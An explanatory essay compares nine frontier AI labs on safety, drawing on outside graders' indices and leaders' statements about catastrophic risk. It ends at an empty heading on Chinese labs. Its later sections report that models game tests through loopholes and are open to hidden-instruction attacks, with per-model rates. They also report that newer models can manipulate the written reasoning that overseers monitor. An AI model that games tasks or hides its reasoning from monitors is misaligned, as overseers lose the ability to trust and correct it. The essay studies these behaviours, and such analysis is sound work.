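# Which leading AI labs are safety-conscious, and how widely their leaders share the concern

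## What makes a lab safety-conscious, and which labs matter?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Nine companies in the United States, China and France are frontier labs or follow closely enough to matter. Several say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

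Assessments differ on how close AI is to AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as a system that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This leaves out physical work and, as he admits, most actual jobs. By that definition, he calls Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model from the lab Anthropic, "almost" AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month by the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

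Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, such as a person using a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It could also happen through misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives one reason the attitudes of a few companies matter: the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers do. Whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. The risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

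Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it also justifies his company's existence. The narrower point doesn't depend on his authority, though. A small number of people decide how long to test a model and whether to release it, and outsiders usually learn of the decision afterwards. A bigger problem for the argument is that a careful lab controls only its own models. If a careless rival is eight weeks behind, the careful lab's caution may delay the risk by only eight weeks.

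### Belief, priority and capacity

People use "safety-conscious" loosely. OpenAI put the word in its 2018 Charter, to describe a rival project that it would stop competing with and start helping, and left it undefined. A workable definition is that a lab is safety-conscious if its decision-makers believe catastrophic risk is real and give up speed, revenue or freedom of action to reduce it. To apply that to an actual company you have to ask about:

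- belief: how likely the lab's leaders think a catastrophe is
- priority: what they will give up to make it less likely
- capacity: whether they have the lead over rivals, the staff and the authority to act on what they believe (a chief executive whose board or investors can overrule her has less of it)

These come apart easily, and two invented cases show how.

Ruth runs a lab and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five. Her closest rival is six weeks behind her and tests less than she does. She calculates that a three-month pause would put the rival ahead, so she cuts her own testing from eight weeks to three and releases the model. Anton runs a lab in another country and thinks talk of extinction is science fiction. The law there requires him to test every model and file the results with a regulator before release. He complies, and when one model fails, he holds it back for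 a month.

Anton looks safer if judged by conduct and Ruth if judged by interviews, but neither method predicts much about what they would do next. If all the rivals agreed to slow down together, Ruth would probably sign that day, while Anton wouldn't understand the concern. If the law lapsed, Anton would stop funding testing.

It is hard to tell how highly Ruth prioritizes reducing the risk. She has given up nothing, but she would say that she reduces the risk by racing, and she might be right if the rival is reckless enough. A leader who didn't care at all would act the same way and could offer the same explanation. So an outsider learns most from sacrifices that someone who didn't care about the risk would rarely make.

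Anton's case resembles a real one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade the labs twice a year. In the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the graders note that the Chinese labs Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, the document in which a lab says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They attribute both labs' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and they call full deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. We can't tell from this what Z.ai's leaders privately believe. They could be worried and see no reason to go beyond the rules.

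Amodei describes a milder form of Ruth's problem from inside a lab. He writes that a leading lab can do more to pull the others towards good practice, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account and needs checking against what Anthropic did.

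### Catastrophe and everyday harm

A lab can take good care of its customers without giving much thought to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's graders assess the two separately. Their "current harms" grade covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks on AI output, incident handling and military use. Their "existential safety" grade covers the lab's strategy for controlling very capable AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety. None of the nine labs scores higher on existential safety than on current harms.

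Product harms cost a company money now. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed the users' self-harm, so even a manager with no views about human extinction has good reason to want fewer such cases. Companies face very little commercial pressure over disasters that haven't happened, but they do face some. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

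Product safety and catastrophe prevention share some engineering, since a filter that blocks requests for poison recipes helps prevent both small crimes and large ones. But a lab could have a polite chatbot and no plan for a model that deceives its overseers. A lab's record on product safety, including any scandal over a rude or biased chatbot, is therefore weak evidence of how concerned it is about catastrophe.

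### The nine labs

The table lists the companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress.

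| Lab | Owner | Head | Best released model by 2 August 2026, with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | For-profit company under the non-profit OpenAI Foundation; Microsoft is a large shareholder | Sam Altman | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq since November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Demis Hassabis | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 |
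| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, with Alexandr Wang over AI | Muse Spark 1.1, 154.3 |
| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Elon Musk | Grok 4.5, 153.9 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, through companies tied to the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 154.4 |
| Alibaba | Listed company | Eddie Wu | Qwen 3.8 Max, 156.4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed company that began at Tsinghua University | Zhang Peng | GLM-5.2, 152.0 |
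| Mistral | Private French company; the chip-equipment maker ASML is a large shareholder | Arthur Mensch | Mistral Medium 3.5, 142.5 |

Altman and Amodei held their posts in November 2026. The other leaders named were in charge at the start of that year. According to WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*, Amodei's sister Daniela is Anthropic's chair and president.

Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba have other businesses whose income could in principle pay for a delay in frontier AI. Anthropic has little else to sell. Its share offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, Moran reports, and when trading opened at $111.50 the company was worth about $2 trillion. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Investors who bought at those share prices expect growth. xAI is now part of what Moran calls a "rocket-and-AI company", which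 has been listed since June.

The choice of nine labs is also slightly arbitrary. The list leaves out Moonshot, a Chinese lab whose Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, higher than any model that Google, Meta, xAI or the other Chinese labs had released by the start of August. It includes Mistral, whose best model in the table scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 had sixteen months earlier.

### Who is ahead

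OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models took the top spot between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of these, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. That is true of models but misleading about companies, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. By the labs in Epoch AI's table, the lead passed between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the days between the arrival of Claude 3 Opus and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its longest run was seven months, from April to November 2025. Anthropic's longest was twelve weeks, and Google DeepMind's was about three weeks.

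From this record alone, OpenAI would be the sensible company to bet on, though not with much confidence. The margins are so small that re-estimating the scores can change the winner. In Epoch AI's earlier table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, and in the later one Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. The uncertainty on each score is several points wide. Epoch also counts a lead from the day of release, so a lab withholding a stronger model, perhaps for safety reasons, appears to be behind.

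The ranking became even less clear in autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Google's Gemini 4 models then took the lead. In November Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Carbon still led narrowly on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology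 and finance, but call it bad at software engineering.

Within one season, each of the three labs had a reasonable claim to be in the lead. Nobody can say today which of them will reach AGI first. This affects capacity, because a lab head who wants to stop for three months can't count on still being ahead afterward.

A win by one of the other six looks less likely but is still possible. The models Meta and xAI released in July reached a level that the leaders had passed about seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that Chinese models had also trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Throughout that period, every model at the top of the index was American.

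Two of the followers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, also matter because they publish the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of many of their models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. The lag may be longer than that, since at 14 points a year an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model.

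If those gaps hold, a dangerous ability that appears at a leading lab in January will be available in a freely downloadable model between May and August, however careful the leading lab was with it. Users can train the safeguards out of an open model, and the lab that published it cannot recall it. What people at Z.ai and DeepSeek think about catastrophe could therefore matter a great deal for misuse, even if neither company takes the lead.

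## How do outside graders rate the labs?

Several outside groups have graded the labs against fixed criteria, working mostly from what the labs publish. The broadest of these efforts is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, covers all nine labs and uses 37 indicators in six domains.

### How the AI Safety Index works

An indicator is a fairly narrow question, such as whether a lab pays outsiders who find holes in its safeguards, or whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. Staff at the Institute collected evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026. They gave it, along with the labs' answers to a 35-question survey, to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

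The reviewers gave each lab a letter grade for each domain they knew enough about. The criteria within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer could give the most weight to testing by outsiders and another to a lab's own tests. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

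| Lab | Overall score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

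The biggest gap in the table is between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth. Some of the smaller differences mean very little. A B- is worth 2.7 and Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+, so the letters evidently round down. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point, though the text of the Institute's report still lists its grade as a C+. Z.ai is one hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, but Alibaba comes out ahead if you average their six letter grades instead.

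Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the reviewers credited it for a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, perhaps partly for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. In this edition, the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current-harms domain. xAI got an F in that domain, where a reviewer cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Averaging the letter grades for the other five domains would put xAI fifth, ahead of Alibaba and Z.ai. Even so, the reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

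### How much the weighting matters

With equal weights, a lab's plan for controlling very capable AI counts as much as its information sharing. A reader worried mainly about catastrophe might want existential safety to count for half the total.

Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is worth 1.3, and its other grades of C+, B-, B-, B and B+ are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.8. Half of 1.3 plus half of 2.8 is 2.05. Here is the same calculation for the top four labs, next to a plain average of all six grades. The plain averages are a little below the published scores because converting scores to letters rounds them down.

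| Lab | Six domains weighted equally | Half the weight on existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.63 |

The labs stay in the same order, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.45 to 0.27, and its lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind grows slightly, from 0.15 to 0.21.

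Weighting the six domains differently would not reorder these four labs, at least on letter grades. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. But the Institute says OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment, though both have a C+, so someone who cared about almost nothing else could put OpenAI first. Someone who cared only about existential safety would have the two tied, with the same poor grade.

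### Why the existential-safety grades are so low

The Institute writes that no company scores above a C- for existential safety, but its table shows none above a D+. The table seems more reliable.

The reviewers said that even the top three labs have "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that matches or exceeds people. These labs score above the others because they have published more safety research and done more to support outside researchers. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

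Some of the criticism is about method. Labs put a lot of hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and in reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". This is true, but a lab that detects a deceptive model can decline to release it. The value of detection therefore depends on whether anyone at the lab is willing to act on the findings, and we can learn little about that from the grade.

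Six labs got an F in this domain, so its grades also don't distinguish between labs that differ quite a lot. Meta and Mistral both got an F, although the reviewers noted that Meta has started to engage with frontier risks and called Mistral the most dismissive of the nine labs.

The risk-assessment domain covers what labs do about catastrophic risks before a release. The grades there are better, with a C+ for each of the top three labs, but none of the nine labs had run human uplift trials on the models under review. These are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, for example by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. OpenAI told the Institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use", so a dangerous model could have harmed the company before the testing was complete.

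### SaferAI's study of the safety frameworks

The index treats safety frameworks as one of six domains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines them much more closely. In it, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

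The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what level is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. The central idea is that a company should first state the most harm it is prepared to risk, then tie test results to protections. For example, if a model passes a certain test of hacking skill, a framework might require safeguards that block a certain share of attacks, and require the company to stop if it can't reach that level.

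Each criterion gets a score between 0% and 100%. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The wording matters because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider a pause.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

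Stelling and colleagues accept that the scores are low partly because the companies are compared with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its rules. But they also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion, and found that a company that copied the best existing practice everywhere would score 54%, three times the median.

Companies could improve most by copying each other in governance, where a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive whose job is to manage these risks, and seven of the twelve companies score zero for involving internal auditors. On other criteria, companies have few good practices to copy. Every company scores below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none commits to looking for kinds of danger that it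 hasn't already listed.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some suspicion. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that weakens its pause pledge. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the study's figures are no longer SaferAI's latest.

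### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series that began at Stanford, scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 facts about their main model. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed many of the questions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. But the drop varied by company: Anthropic lost 5 points and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

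IBM came first with 95 points. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Amazon in a middle group that averages 36. They say the large American labs are there because these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

This index is the least useful of the three for judging concern about catastrophe. A company earns points for disclosing how much water it used in training, how it pays the people who label its data, and which businesses are its largest customers. A lab could publish all of this and still have no plan for a model that its staff can't control. IBM's score probably owes more to its type of business than to concern about catastrophe, since companies that sell mainly to other companies are consistently more transparent.

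### Where the rankings agree

| Lab | Future of Life Institute: overall score | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Wan and colleagues: transparency group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | middle (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | no framework | not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | no framework | middle |
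| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | no framework | middle |
| Mistral | 0.33 | no framework | bottom |

Anthropic does best or close to best among the nine labs on all three measures. In the transparency index, it discloses everything OpenAI does, and more, except for payments to people who report flaws and the policy on deleting user data. xAI and Mistral do badly on all three measures.

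The rankings agree less on second place. OpenAI comes second in the first two, but Wan and colleagues rank Google above OpenAI for transparency, and Meta below both.

The framework study also reverses the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, putting Meta one percentage point ahead. That gap means nothing in itself, given how much judgement goes into the scores, but the near-tie is odd when other graders put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, a tracker run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only what a framework promises. Meta describes particular disasters and how a model could contribute to them, whereas Google DeepMind uses phrases like "if deemed necessary", which give it more discretion. The other graders also count things like safety research, where Google DeepMind has done more.

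The graders' agreement on the top labs is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. For its safety-framework domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. All the graders also read many of the same documents, so if a lab's documents are misleading, the graders will tend to make the same mistake.

### What the grades miss

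As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains, the index's reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and the companies' own disclosures. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish a lab with poor safety practices from one that publishes too little about its practices. It has to assume official reports are true, and it can't see how well a lab protects its model weights from theft. It also says its method may undervalue safety culture, which is roughly whether a lab thanks or sidelines engineers who raise problems.

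Outside ratings can make a careful lab that publishes little look worse than it is, and a lab that writes a good framework but ignores it look better. The second error has already happened on a small scale. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues mention the episode as a limit of their method, since they score promises at face value.

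Publishing a framework is also becoming weaker evidence that a lab's leaders care about safety. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, whatever their leaders think of the subject, and each violation of it can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Another problem is that answering the survey itself raises a lab's grade. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give the reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and got the five highest scores, though perhaps labs that care about safety are also more willing to answer. xAI failed to answer for the first time in this edition, and its grade dropped to an F. In the index by Wan and colleagues, companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher.

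Chinese labs may score lower because much of the index rewards voluntary promises. In China a lab's duties come mostly from the state, which can require it to register its algorithms and pass a security assessment before release, so the Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules. State regulation only partly excuses low scores, because at the time of grading no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed the catastrophic risks of frontier AI.

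The grades are also becoming outdated. They use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the labs released their autumn models. On 2 December, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects.

### Does it matter that the Institute is a campaigner?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". One indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The indicator would count against a company whose leaders fear superintelligence but refuse to sign, for instance because they think a ban would fail.

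The statement has little effect on the ranking because it is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, it could change a lab's overall score by at most 0.07. That could swap Z.ai and Alibaba but is far too little to change the order of the top four.

The choice of reviewers probably matters more. One of them, the computer scientist David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in his statement on the Institute's website. Reviewers who thought extinction was a remote possibility would presumably have given fewer Fs for existential safety. I find it harder to see how the reviewers' views would favour one lab over another, since the panel also criticised the labs it ranked highest, for example Anthropic for its military work and OpenAI for its lobbying. I therefore trust the ranking more than the grades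 themselves.

### Testing the models instead

The grades describe companies, and a company with good policies can still release a badly behaved model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests the models themselves. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

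Google DeepMind did much better on a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. So the tests broadly support the scorecards on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, while Google DeepMind's standing depends on the model and the type of danger. The tests can't show what a lab would do if a model failed badly just before its release date.

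### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which makes open models, came last in its first appearance in the index. The company told the news agency AFP that the index's method doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

This point has some merit. One indicator is whether a lab stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company that runs its models on its own servers can check who is doing this and refuse. Once someone has downloaded a Mistral model, Mistral can't do that or monitor how the person uses it. Some people also think that open models are safer for society because they let outside researchers study them and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. The index's scoring reflects little of that view.

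But most of what Mistral lacks has nothing to do with whether its models are open. It could publish a whistleblower policy and a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and haven't delivered one. Mistral could also have explained its approach by answering the survey. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times". Z.ai, which also makes open models, did answer, and scored more than twice as much as Mistral, though its grade was still only a D-.

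Mistral also does badly when graders reward openness. In the transparency index, developers of open models score above average, and IBM reached 95 points with one, but Mistral is in the bottom group. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such models are, described the Mistral 3 family in December 2025 as "Lightweight on Openness".

Open models may need more care before release, because they can't be recalled afterwards. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. An open model from Nvidia had the worst result on the hidden-instructions test, at 94.3%. iAfrica's account gives no figures for Mistral, so this argument is about open models in general rather than Mistral in particular.

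In August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images for unsafe content. Anyone running an open model can add it as a filter, so it contributes to safety in a way that suits Mistral's business. It would help a customer who wants protection, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave the filter out.

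## What do the labs' leaders say about catastrophic risk?

The documents the graders read contain little evidence of what a lab's chief executive believes. Public statements provide somewhat more, though leaders make them knowing that investors, regulators and possible recruits are listening. The most useful statements are those made before the speaker had a company to protect, or those that contradict something the speaker said earlier.

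In May 2023, the heads of the three leading labs, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, also signed. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes that Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed too. Musk and Zuckerberg didn't. The statement doesn't call for any particular policy, so a lab head could agree with it without changing how their lab operates.

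### Amodei and his co-founders

Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he disagreed with its approach to safety, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*, and helped found Anthropic in 2021. He says he has worked on AI's risks since 2016. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and has every tool available to a person working online. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized the essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly.

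He fears losing control of AI systems, and he fears that people will use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He also fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, which gives him a reason to keep developing it despite the other two fears.

Amodei has sounded more optimistic at times. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely, who thought him the most worried lab head apart from Musk, took the essay as a sign that even Amodei was changing his public emphasis as his company grew.

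Another founder of Anthropic expects a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively, and calls that step "the ultimate risk", according to an April 2026 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Jack Clark, also a founder, talks more about rival states. In a May 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column, he points out that the Cold War powers found ways to talk to each other about nuclear weapons and says governments will have to do the same for AI.

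### Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman's statements have changed more than anyone else's. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*. He asked the senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Two weeks later, he signed the extinction statement. That November, he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct.

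The milder phase lasted about two years. At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, in December 2024, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". Asked whether anyone would work out how to avoid the existential threats, he said he had faith in researchers. Morrow (2024), in *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not*, complained that he was assuming a great deal. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. According to Euro2day's *Άλτμαν*, he wrote a month later that "takeoff" had begun and had so far been much less strange than one might expect. But he added that a small misalignment, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, could do a lot of damage.

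He may have changed his mind as chatbots turned out to be fairly obedient. But he also had other reasons to sound calmer. Lovely points to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the company grew. Beebom mentions a contract under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared it had reached AGI. That contract gave OpenAI a reason to describe AGI as close and unremarkable.

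The warnings resumed in 2026. In September, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more upbeat, calling the model a "generational leap" and saying it could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' September *Behind the Curtain* column (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist has gone further than either of them. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and he reports that this is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He says he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the labs share safety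 standards. He also worries about concentrated power, because a few people with a large computer may soon be able to do what once took thousands of experts.

Pachocki also says that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this may be the wrong thing for the field to do collectively. His position is very close to that of Ruth, the fictional lab head who races because her rivals do.

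### Hassabis, Legg and Musk

Shane Legg's concern is among the oldest on record. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI is a few years away and expects its impact to be as much as ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. On 14 July 2026 he proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), labs would give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for hacking ability, biological risk, weak safeguards and signs of deception. So he seems to take both misuse and misalignment seriously, but the plan doesn't show which worries him more.

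Hassabis reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who has said little about extinction. But when *60 Minutes* asked Pichai in 2023 about the downside of AI, he answered that at some point humanity loses control of the technology. The programme's narrator then explained this as a worry about disinformation and fake images.

Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, mainly about loss of control. He has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In 2023 he backed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in AI development, and later that year he launched xAI.

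### Zuckerberg, Wang and Mensch

Mark Zuckerberg has been the most consistent of the American lab heads in playing down the risk. In 2014 he invited Musk to dinner to persuade him to tone down his warnings, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. When an interviewer asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical".

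His answer in April 2024 was narrower and covered only the next year. He said nothing the field would be working on in that time came near posing existential risks. The danger he talks about now is concentrated power. In July 2026 he presented "personal superintelligence" for everyone as protection against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

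Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, may be more worried than his boss. Shortly before he joined the company in 2025, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. They treat loss of control as a serious danger and expect states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from racing to superintelligence. Wang may not have applied those views to decisions at Meta.

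Arthur Mensch of Mistral told The New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. Someone who thinks machines can't match people has little reason to fear that machines will overpower them. But models have improved a great deal since then, and he may not say the same today.

### The heads of the Chinese labs

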